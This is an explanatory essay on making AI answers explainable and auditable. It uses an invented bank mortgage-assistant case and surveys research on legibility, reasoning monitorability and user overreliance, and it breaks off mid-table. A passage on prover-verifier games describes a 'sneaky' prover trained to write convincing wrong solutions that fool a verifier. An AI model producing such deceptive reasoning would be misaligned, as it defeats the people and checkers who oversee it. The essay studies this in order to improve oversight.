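# Explaining AI Answers to Users and Auditing AI Reasoning

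## What explainability and auditability mean

Regulators, companies and researchers want AI systems to be explainable and auditable. Explainability is how well the person who receives a system's output can understand it and the reasons that come with it. Auditability is how well someone independent can later check what the system did and whether its reasoning holds. The idea of an audit came to AI from fields such as finance and health care, where examiners compare an organisation's records with a standard. Explainability came out of research on machine-learning models that even specialists struggled to understand. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies now use AI systems in decisions about people, who want to know the reasons for those decisions. The bodies that oversee the decisions also want evidence of how they were made.

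### An answer in March, a complaint in September

The following case is invented. In March a customer asks her bank's mortgage assistant, a chat program built on a language model, whether she can afford to borrow 200,000 over 30 years. The assistant replies that the loan is affordable. At 4% interest the monthly payment is 954.83. Her net income is 3,000 a month, and bank policy caps mortgage payments at 35% of net income, or 1,050. Since 954.83 is below 1,050, the loan passes. In September she complains to the bank that the advice was wrong.

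The arithmetic is easy to redo. With a monthly rate r of 0.04/12 and 360 payments, each payment is 200,000 × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−360), or 954.83.

In March the customer needs an answer she can follow well enough to make her decision. She needs to know that "affordable" means only that the payment falls under the bank's cap, which does not guarantee her a loan, and that the test ignores what she spends on childcare. She also needs to see which figures she can correct. If she actually takes home 2,700 a month instead of 3,000, the cap drops to 945 and the same loan fails. A good explanation therefore makes the 3,000 easy to notice and leaves out details she doesn't need, such as the model's version number.

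The investigator who picks up the complaint in September needs different information, little of which is in a word-for-word copy of the answer. The investigator has to find out whether the 4% came from the bank's rate table or the model supplied it unprompted, whether 35% was the cap in force that day, and whether the customer typed in 3,000 or the assistant read it from her account. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank in almost the same position. Months after the bank deploys a mortgage assistant, a loan officer passes on a complaint from a customer who followed the assistant's guidance and later heard from the bank's underwriters that the recommended product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version of the model was live, which instructions and settings were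 active, and who had approved them. The paper says that in many current deployments this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads.

### What goes into the answer

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. At each step, it uses all the text available to it to calculate which piece is likely to come next. Following the mortgage answer from the start helps show what the investigator could hope to recover.

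Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text, before the customer types anything, and the customer's question does not change them. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), notes that weights carry no link back to the training documents by default. What the model learned about mortgages in training can therefore shape the answer without leaving a trace an investigator could follow.

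The bank then adds instructions, which the customer normally never sees: what the assistant is for, what it must refuse, perhaps how to test affordability. Her question goes in after them. The bank's software may search the bank's own files and paste in the passages it finds, in this case the page of lending policy with the 35% cap. The model can also use tools. It writes out a request, ordinary software carries the request out, and the result comes back as more text: 4% from the rate table, 954.83 from a calculator. The model then writes its reasoning text, the intermediate text that comes before an answer, and after that the answer itself. (The order is looser in practice, since a model may reason again after each tool result.)

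The sources listed with an answer may not have contributed to it. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish documents that the software gave the model before it answered from documents that a person or program found afterwards to support the answer. In their view, the second kind only simulates a trace. The customer can't tell the difference, because a link under the answer looks the same either way. Even a passage that the model did receive shows only that the 35% cap was available to it. The model might have produced the same number from its weights without using the passage.

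Other software can also change the text. Some deployments rewrite the customer's question before the model receives it, or filter the model's answer before the customer sees it. An investigator who doesn't know about the filter may blame the model for a sentence it didn't write.

| Part | In the mortgage case | Does the customer see it? | Can the bank keep it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The trained model | No | Only if the bank holds the model itself; otherwise just a name or version label |
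| Instructions | The bank's rules for the assistant | Usually not | Yes |
| Retrieved documents | The policy page with the 35% cap | If the assistant displays its sources | Yes, by copying the passages |
| Tool results | 4% and 954.83 | Only as figures in the answer | Yes |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote before answering | Sometimes, as a summary | Depends on the provider |
| Final answer | "Affordable", with the figures | Yes | Yes |

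An investigator would naturally ask for the reasoning text first, but the bank may have no readable copy. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw text. A developer can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models return an empty field by default. Either way, the developer also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, to send back unchanged as the conversation continues. The bank could keep that copy, but Anthropic's server decrypts it. On several of the models, a request to reproduce the reasoning in the answer may be refused. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, calls this kind of text "reasoning tokens". A bank that plans to rely on reasoning text in a dispute should find out beforehand what its provider will supply.

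A bank may also keep fewer records than it could. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people running a system didn't hide information but didn't record it because they didn't realise anyone would need it.

### Six overlapping terms

Writers on this subject use at least six words for what the customer and the investigator want, and they don't all use them the same way.

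The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, in its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), treats explainability as a feature of a system, which has it if someone can explain in non-technical terms how it works to a person without expertise. Hohensinner and colleagues treat it as an activity, often carried out after the output exists, that produces reasons people can understand. The activity view suits language models better because the assistant can give the customer a clear account of one answer even though nobody could explain the whole model to her.

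Hohensinner and colleagues define interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which people can understand a model's internals without extra tools. A small decision tree is interpretable. If the bank replaced the assistant with a single rule, "pass any loan whose payment is at most 35% of net income", anyone could read the entire system. Nobody can read a large language model that way, so its users have to rely on explanations instead.

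Other documents define explainability and interpretability differently. The glossary in *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* gives explainability as one of the meanings of interpretability, so the two terms mean nearly the same thing. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework now under revision, distinguishes the two. It uses explainability for how a system reached a decision, and interpretability for why it did and what the decision means to the user. Interpretability in NIST's sense is much of what the customer needs in March, but in the sense Hohensinner and colleagues use, it is of no interest to her. A contract that demands "an interpretable system" without defining the term could therefore oblige a supplier to do either of two unrelated things.

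Transparency concerns whether information is available, not whether anyone understands it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, apply the word to information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use. If the bank published every weight in its model, the system would become more transparent, but the customer would not understand it any better. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can itself make a system opaque. The EU AI Act uses the word more broadly. *Transparency Obligations*, a page on an unofficial guide to the Act, quotes wording that defines transparency as developing and using systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". This definition makes explainability part of transparency, whereas Verma and colleagues treat the two as separate concepts.

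Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links from an output back to its sources, settings, assumptions and responsible people. Ojewale and colleagues define it in almost the same way. Without traceability, a bank could publish its rate table and lending policy and still be unable to show which rate went into a particular customer's answer. With it, an investigator could start from the answer "affordable" and trace the 4% rate behind it to an entry in the rate table, and then to whoever maintains the table.

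The definition in *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* is narrower and runs in the opposite direction, following a data input forward through sampling, labelling, processing and decision. The customer's 3,000 could be traceable in that sense, but the bank's choice to let a chat program answer affordability questions could not, because it isn't a data input. The definition in Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) is much more demanding. It requires showing how the system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Taken strictly, this makes explanation part of traceability, so a bank that could trace every step but not explain why its assistant behaves as it does would not meet the requirement.

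Reviewability covers the whole process around a decision. Cobbe and colleagues derive the idea from English administrative law, under which courts reviewing an official's decision mostly examine whether the official reached it properly, rather than whether the outcome was right. Although that law imposes no general duty to give reasons, a court can still check, for instance, whether the decision-maker took irrelevant facts into account. For an automated decision, it could often do this by looking at what went into the model, without understanding how the model works. A reviewable system is one whose operators keep suitable records at every stage, from the decision to commission it, through building and use, to any later investigation.

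Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish records *from* a system from records *about* it. The log entry with the 4% is a record from the assistant. The minutes of the meeting that approved the assistant for mortgage questions are a record about it. If the real mistake was using a chat program for affordability advice at all, the investigator will find it in the minutes, and no explanation of the model would have revealed it.

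Cobbe and colleagues say operators should record only information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to whoever is owed the account. Someone must therefore still be able to understand the information, but that may now be a court or a regulator instead of the customer.

Verma and colleagues treat reviewability as part of auditability, which they define as the capacity of a system, including the processes by which people develop and maintain it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. They add that a system can have this capacity whether or not it is transparent or explainable. But they also call transparency and explainability critical contributory factors in effective auditing, and list the lack of explainability in complex models among the barriers to it. They seem to mean that explainability helps an audit but isn't a condition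 of one, which would make these statements compatible, although the word "critical" suggests a stronger dependence.

The phrase "predefined standards" also matters, because a definition that covers only compliance would let the investigator stop too early. An auditor who tests the mortgage answer against the 35% cap will find that it complies, but that test doesn't show whether 4% was a sensible rate to assume for 30 years. Auditability therefore has to include whether the reasoning holds.

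*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that often share a name in discussions of AI systems that act through tools. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of making that determination. In the paper, a check can return "comply" or "violate", or the rule may be undecidable from the record. Suppose the bank's log shows that the assistant consulted the rate table but not what figure came back. The investigator can't determine from this log whether the assistant used the bank's rate.

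Nian and colleagues decide against making interpretability a separate dimension of auditability because they think the fidelity of the record (whether it preserves enough fields to reconstruct each action) largely captures it. This part of their scheme is less convincing. Fidelity may be enough for a specialist with the right software, but a log can preserve every field of the March exchange and still be incomprehensible to the customer, or to a complaints officer who has never seen a log.

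## Following an argument and being able to check it

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow a piece of reasoning and see what would have to be checked. The mortgage assistant's March answer is fairly legible because it gives the payment, the income and the cap as separate figures. But the customer can follow every sentence and still have no way to find out whether the bank's cap was 35%.

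### What makes reasoning legible

The term "epistemic legibility" grew out of spot-checking nonfiction books, where a reader picks a few claims and looks up whether they hold. This is easier when the reader can tell which claims the conclusion depends on and where to look for the evidence. An answer can be easy to check and still be wrong. Suppose the assistant had told the customer that 35% of 3,000 is 1,150. She could redo the multiplication, get 1,050 and tell the bank exactly where the answer went wrong. If the assistant had said only "you can comfortably afford this", she would have no calculation to check. That answer might be true, but anyone who doubts it has to guess at the reasons behind it and then respond to each guess.

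Writers make their reasoning legible mostly by being specific. They say what they believe, using numbers or ranges instead of words like "probably" and "a lot". Even a very wide range is fine, because a reader can still dispute it. They name the evidence for each belief, even if it's only personal experience or a hunch, and cite a page rather than a whole book. They set out the steps from the evidence to the conclusion. Examples also help, as long as the reader can tell which are evidence and which are illustrations. An example is evidence if the writer would change their mind on finding it false. It also helps to identify the one or two reasons that would weaken the conclusion most if they were wrong, because a reader with ten minutes will want to check those.

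Problems with vocabulary are harder to notice. Readers look up a technical term they don't recognize, but not one that looks like ordinary English. A customer who thinks "affordable" in the March answer accounts for her childcare costs has misread it, and nothing alerts her to the mistake. When writing is legible, readers who lack the background can at least tell that they haven't understood it.

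Precision takes time, often makes prose dull, and attracts more objections, because a precise claim is easier to object to than a vague one. It can also help people who act in bad faith. For example, if a bank publishes exactly how its assistant tests affordability, applicants learn which figure to inflate.

### The imprisoned reader

In one thought experiment, a computer scientist named Carol is in prison for phishing, and her sentence bars her from using the internet. She borrows a book on encryption algorithms from the prison library and understands all of it. She wants to read about a dozen of the journal articles it cites, partly to check whether the author reported them correctly. The librarian looks up the price and refuses to get them. A year later, Carol is free and finds the articles with a few searches.

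If legibility is a relation between a text and its reader, the book became more legible on the day of Carol's release. The text didn't change, but Carol had been unable to verify any of its claims and could now verify them at leisure, and a property that concerns ease of checking ought to reflect that. Treating legibility as a relation also helps explain why readers come away from the same text with different interpretations, some of them confident and wrong.

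The opposing view is that legibility depends mostly on the text. The book gave Carol the references and enough detail to know what to look up, so she knew what she hadn't verified. Her sentence stopped her from going further, and the author could have done nothing about that. People who hold this view accept that readers matter, but they think legibility varies between readers much less than background knowledge does, so it's reasonable to call a book legible without saying to whom.

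Naming access separately resolves much of the disagreement. In prison, Carol could follow the book and see what to check, but she had no access to the articles. The definition of legibility mentions "a given reader" because whether someone can follow a text depends on what they know. The definition doesn't require the reader to have access to the sources. The bank's customer is in Carol's position if only staff can open the lending policy. Simpler wording won't help her, so the bank would have to show her the policy or let somebody she trusts look at it.

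### Four cases

Carol understood something that she couldn't check. The reverse is possible too, which gives four combinations.

| | The reader can check it | The reader can't check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The reader understands it** | The customer redoes the payment calculation and gets 954.83 | The customer reads that the cap is 35% but can't open the policy |
| **The reader doesn't understand it** | A clerk who knows nothing about mortgages confirms that the rate table gives 4% for that day | The bank holds only an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning text |

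A lot of routine checking is like the clerk's and consists of comparing one entry with another, and a computer can check a mathematical proof that no person has read through. The customer who can't open the policy is probably the most likely to make a mistake. People usually notice when they can't follow a document, but someone who follows it easily may not notice that she has taken the 35% on trust.

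### The separability argument

The four cases support an argument that understanding and checking are separate things:

1. To understand an argument is to grasp what it says and why its conclusion is meant to follow.
2. To check an argument is to compare it with something that doesn't depend on the speaker, such as a source document, a measurement or a fresh calculation.
3. Each can happen without the other.
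4. Therefore a measure of one is not a measure of the other.

The definition of understanding is intentionally independent of truth, so Carol would have understood the book just as well if its author had misreported every article.

The definition of checking is less secure. Suppose the assistant had given a payment of 954.83 and a cap of 1,050, then concluded that the loan exceeds the cap. The customer would catch this mistake just by understanding the argument, without looking anything up. One could say she compared the answer with the rules of arithmetic, which don't depend on the assistant, and so the definition still holds. But then, for mistakes inside an argument, understanding it well and checking it are nearly the same activity. They differ for facts from outside the text, in this case the rate, the cap and her income.

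The conclusion also claims slightly too much. Height and weight can vary separately, but height is still some guide to weight. Similarly, clear answers might turn out to be the ones that people can check. It still follows that nobody should use a score for understanding as a score for checking without first showing that the two go together for the readers and questions at hand.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) makes a similar distinction, between explainability and legibility. In the paper, explainability means giving an account of how a model reasoned, correctly or not, and legibility means that someone can verify a solution, however the model reached it. The paper adds that either can exist without the other. Its "legibility" is closer to checkability than to the broader sense used so far.

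Checking without understanding works only for narrow comparisons. The clerk can confirm that 4% matches the table, but it takes someone who understands mortgages to ask whether today's rate is a sensible assumption for 30 years of payments. Someone has to understand what the comparisons show together, but it needn't be the customer. An investigator with the records and some knowledge of lending can check an answer that the customer couldn't follow. Even if the customer did follow it, that would give the investigator no extra evidence about where the 4% came from.

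An auditor doesn't need explanations to understand a system either. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) describes how an investigator can instead study what a system's makers designed it to do and why they built it that way, or examine its inputs, outputs and real-world results. Kroll's example of studying results is a review by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a tool that scores arrestees' risk for bail decisions. ProPublica didn't need to follow the reasoning behind any single score to find that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

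Kroll is wary of explanations because wrong outputs can come with them too, and a plausible one can be especially persuasive to people who already tend to believe machines. He would rather have organisations record their assumptions, their choices and their grounds for judging a system adequate. In his view, inscrutability is always a choice by the people who control the system. That fits the bank's decision to let a chat program answer affordability questions, since whoever made it could have written down why. It fits a language model's weights less well, because nobody chose what the model learned about mortgages in training. Kroll could reply that deploying a system one can't examine is also a choice, and he calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. That would settle who is responsible, but the investigator would still not know why the model produced that particular answer in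 March.

A second objection is that people can't contest what they don't understand. A customer who doesn't realise that the 3,000 stands for her take-home pay won't object that she takes home 2,700. A bank that kept perfect records but gave baffling answers would therefore hear about fewer of its mistakes. This is a very good reason to explain answers to customers, and it is consistent with the separability argument. But once she has complained, the bank has to establish which income figure the assistant used and where it came from, and her understanding of the answer can't settle that. Kroll mentions American credit laws and the EU's data protection regulation, which let people review decisions about themselves or correct the data behind them. To use such a right, she has to understand the answer well enough to spot the wrong figure, and someone has to have kept a record of that figure.

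### Prover-verifier games

Whether clear reasoning is also checkable is partly an empirical question, which an early set of experiments tested with school mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, took a model from the GPT-4 family and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The main experiment collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

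The remedy that the researchers tested was a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a verifier built with roughly a thousandth of the computing power scores them. Write v(x, z) for the verifier's verdict on a solution z to a problem x, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The prover's work is checkable by this verifier if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution z is correct and v(x, z) = 1.
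- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every incorrect solution z that any prover of the same kind could produce, v(x, z) = 0.

Real models only approximate these conditions. In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains in two roles, earning reward when the verifier gives a high score to a correct solution from the "helpful" prover or an incorrect one from the "sneaky" prover. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once tends to stop working.

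In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then multiplied 5 by 9 to get 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. All the multiplication was then correct, so a reader had to go back to the question to see that Aliya's age should have been multiplied by 3, not 5.

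By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they could judge the starting model's, but the prover had gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports it as 60% accuracy instead of 80%. People also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on. This may mean that what fools a small model also fools people, but the result comes from a flawed pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

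The 45-second test measures how well people can check an answer when everything they need is on the screen, which was not Carol's situation. Training a mortgage assistant this way might well make its payment calculation clearer, but it couldn't make the 35% cap easier to verify for someone without the policy. The method also requires problems with known answers, which don't exist for much of the advice people want from a bank.

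Some of the legibility tax may arise because the same text has to both solve the problem and be easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem however it likes and training another to turn the result into something checkable. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. Their solver answered 57.0% of test questions correctly, the solver and translator together 56.9%, and a prover trained much as in the original game 22.3%. The tax almost vanished, but the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, since the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations with people, so it isn't known whether readers find them easier to check. Their system also counts a translation as "faithful" if it ends in the solver's answer, even if it shows steps the solver didn't take.

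### Measuring the legibility of reasoning text

Ratings by people are slow to collect, so developers often ask another AI model to judge reasoning text. *CLORE* (2026) has three commercial models estimate what percentage of a text is illegible or irrelevant to the problem, and tells them to ignore whether the final answer is correct. *Ring-Zero* (2026) defines comprehensibility as how far a human reader can follow the steps without outside context or heavy mental effort, but its judge compares two texts and picks the one with better logic, clearer expression and fewer reasoning flaws. A clear text with a mistake could lose that comparison, so the score reflects both how easy the text is to follow and whether its reasoning is correct.

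In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) judge reasoning text by testing whether a weaker model can use it, rather than by opinion. This matters because one way to supervise very capable models is to have weaker ones check their reasoning. The researchers collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning text from 12 openly available models working on competition mathematics, logic puzzles from law-school admission tests and graduate-level science questions.

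Some of their measures concern efficiency: the length of each text, the share of steps that nearly repeat an earlier step, and the number of times the text abandons one approach for another. A text consisting only of "the answer is 5" would score well on all three, even though it contains no reasoning.

To fill the gap, Roytburg and colleagues gave a weaker model the first part of a text that had ended in a correct answer, and had it finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer parts. Let μ(x) be the share of problems that the weaker model gets right after the first x% of the steps. First-order transfer utility is the average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, …, 100, so it is high when the text helps from early on. A text could achieve that by giving away the answer in its opening line, and a second measure guards against this. Let h(x) be the share of texts for which the weaker model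 first succeeds at x%, leaving out those where it never does. Second-order transfer utility is

−Σ h(x) log h(x) / log 50,

where 50 is the number of points tested. It equals 1 when first successes are spread evenly along the text and 0 when they all fall at the same point.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for first-order transfer | Rank for second-order transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
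| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last for first-order transfer, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were also among the most accurate, came first and third. The overall correlation between accuracy and transfer was only −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing and most efficient models produce the least transferable reasoning, but these results give that only mixed support. Transfer was more strongly correlated with length, at 0.68, and longer texts helped the weaker model more. The ranking stayed broadly the same after a statistical adjustment for length, so length does not fully explain the differences. The ranking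 also held up when the researchers used only the parts of each text before the correct answer first appeared.

They then tested whether weak models can also check the reasoning they can continue. They gave weak models a mixture of correct and incorrect texts and had them flag the incorrect ones. In mathematics, first-order transfer strongly predicted precision, the share of flagged texts that were wrong. The correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers had planted and 0.87 for the models' own errors. In the logic puzzles, the correlation was 0.82 for planted errors, but higher transfer didn't help the weak model find more of them. On the science questions, no relationship remained after adjusting for length.

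This is roughly the pattern we would expect from the separability argument. A checker can redo a step of algebra from the page, but to check a claim in graduate-level chemistry it may need facts that it doesn't have and can't derive from the text, which puts it in much the same position as Carol. The evidence comes from only a dozen models and no human readers, and the correlations don't show that making a text more transferable would make it easier to check.

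The weaker model in this test succeeds only by reaching the correct answer, so its ability at the task may affect the score. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) adapted the test to measure only how well the outside models could follow the text. They hid the question from these models and had them guess the original model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Using three small models and school mathematics, they compared training that rewards only correct answers with training on worked examples. For two of the three models, the answer-only training produced text that was harder to follow. The third could already solve many of the problems before training, which fits their hypothesis that the drift comes from learning unfamiliar tasks.

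Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting a model's drift from human language limits the reward it can earn, and they take this to suggest that reasoning can't become easier to monitor without some loss of performance. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because it measures drift over the reasoning and the answer together, as the average statistical divergence between what people would write and what the model produces. A model that grows ever more certain of the right answer drifts without limit on this measure, even if its reasoning stays in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but maintain that such drift would still change what the reasoning means.

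Reasoning text can run to hundreds of steps, so a reader also has to decide which ones to check. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording shows which steps mattered to the model's answer. They cut the text off after each step, had the model finish from there 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as consequential if adding it substantially changed that frequency. In one geometry problem, two similarly worded steps each suggested there might be a mistake in the working. One made no difference, while the other, which led to a sign error in the position of a point, raised the probability of the original answer from about 52% to about 94%.

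AI judges that read the text did better than a simple baseline at picking out the consequential steps, but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the data would allow. A model trained specially for the task came close to that limit when the reasoning had ended in a wrong answer, but stayed far from it when the answer was right. A step that moved a model towards its answer isn't necessarily one that the conclusion logically depends on, so an investigator who wants to know whether the loan passes the bank's test might reasonably check different steps.

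## How explanations and sources affect users' judgement

Supporters of explanations often hope that people will reject an AI's answer when they see bad reasons for it. If people accept a wrong answer instead, this is called overreliance. Researchers test this hope by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers and varying what accompanies each answer.

Such an experiment needs two figures. Let a be the share of right answers that people accept, and b the share of wrong answers that they accept. Material that helps people judge widens the gap between a and b, whereas material that only persuades them raises both. If a fraction p of the answers is wrong, the share of judgements that people get right is

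(1 − p)a + p(1 − b).

When wrong answers are rare, b hardly affects this total, so overall accuracy can hide a large increase in overreliance.

### Explanations compared with sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, but participants didn't know the proportion. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each of four formats: alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, and with both. The explanations gave details that supported the answer, not an account of how the system produced it. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

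| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of participants' accuracy on right and wrong answers. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by 10. When an answer already had sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Explanations also made people more confident and less curious. For right answers without sources, the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71.4% to 28.2% with an explanation.

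Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, so any benefit they got from the sources came without reading them. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly if they opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they didn't. Part of this difference may come from the kind of person who clicks. Those who clicked still usually ended up with the wrong answer, even though the links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Some participants wrote that the presence of sources alone made an answer more credible, so links to poor sources might well have increased overreliance.

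Explanations did help people reject wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. For example, one wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Readers could find the mistake without checking another source. The contradictions arose by chance in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so differences between the questions may explain part of the effect.

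Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly. Even with no explanation or sources, participants found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones. The percentages would probably be very different for everyday questions, so the direction of the effects is more informative.

### A document, three passages or an explanation

Most of Theta's users never checked anything, but Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, studied people whose whole task was to check. The 162 participants, in three equal groups, judged 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and its main findings, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword-matching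 program ranked most relevant to the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model. The researchers excluded responses from people who seemed not to have used the material.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
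| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The estimates in the last two rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations were significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either of the other groups. This had little effect on overall accuracy because most answers were right and the explanation group accepted nearly all of those. If half of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 69% with explanations and 82% with either the article or the passages.

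The type of answer mattered too. For short facts, such as the location of a study, accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations, who accepted far more of these answers than any other group. People with passages were also slightly less accurate than people with the full article on these answers, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Irons and colleagues present this comparison as exploratory. The result makes sense, though, because three paragraphs may contain a location but not everything that a summary draws on. In the mortgage case, one paragraph of the lending policy would be enough to check the 35% cap, but not to judge whether the customer can afford the loan for 30 years.

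The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the language model to justify every answer it received, including the wrong ones. It sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, and they kept those texts. Participants, however, had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. They had good reason to mistake a one-sided justification for an impartial assessment, and they couldn't open the article to find out. A model told to look for errors might have produced much more useful explanations. Still, participants trusted the AI that had produced the answers more when they saw these explanations, which is a warning to anyone who plans to use one model to assure users that another's answers are right.

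### When explanations help

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) make the best case for explanations in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose to overrely on AI, often without realizing it, by weighing effort against the value of a right answer. Someone with an AI's answer can do the task alone, use the explanation to verify the answer, or just accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes verifying much easier than doing the task, and when a right answer is worth the effort.

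On this view, many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved people no work. When a question is about a passage of text, for instance, checking the explanation requires reading the passage, which takes about as much effort as answering the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead used mazes, in five experiments with 731 participants in total. A simulated AI suggested an exit, with or without an explanation. In easy mazes, the explanation made no difference to overreliance. In harder ones, people given an explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people without one. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to use, and people also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more. In a final experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when they were easier to understand or when the maze was harder.

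Mazes are an ideal setting for explanations because checking a proposed route is much easier than finding one, and everything needed for the check is on the screen. Users can check the multiplication behind the 1,050 in the mortgage answer just as easily, but to check the 35% they would have to open the bank's policy, which an explanation doesn't make any easier. The results of Kim and colleagues also fit the idea that explanations help when they make answers easier to check. Their participants caught mistakes when the explanation itself contained the figures that exposed them.

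Other studies report improvements that are harder to interpret. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that required them to evaluate trust, with and without step-by-step explanations from a language model. Explanations improved their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. These are averages over all the questions, so they don't show whether the volunteers judged better or were just more willing to follow the model. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people can improve their results by accepting everything an AI says if it is more accurate than they are. An explanation that encouraged them to do so would seem to help until the AI made a mistake.

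Explanations that give reasons to doubt an answer might also help people who can't verify it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They were split into five groups of 25, and each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, earning a small bonus for every correct judgement.

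| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
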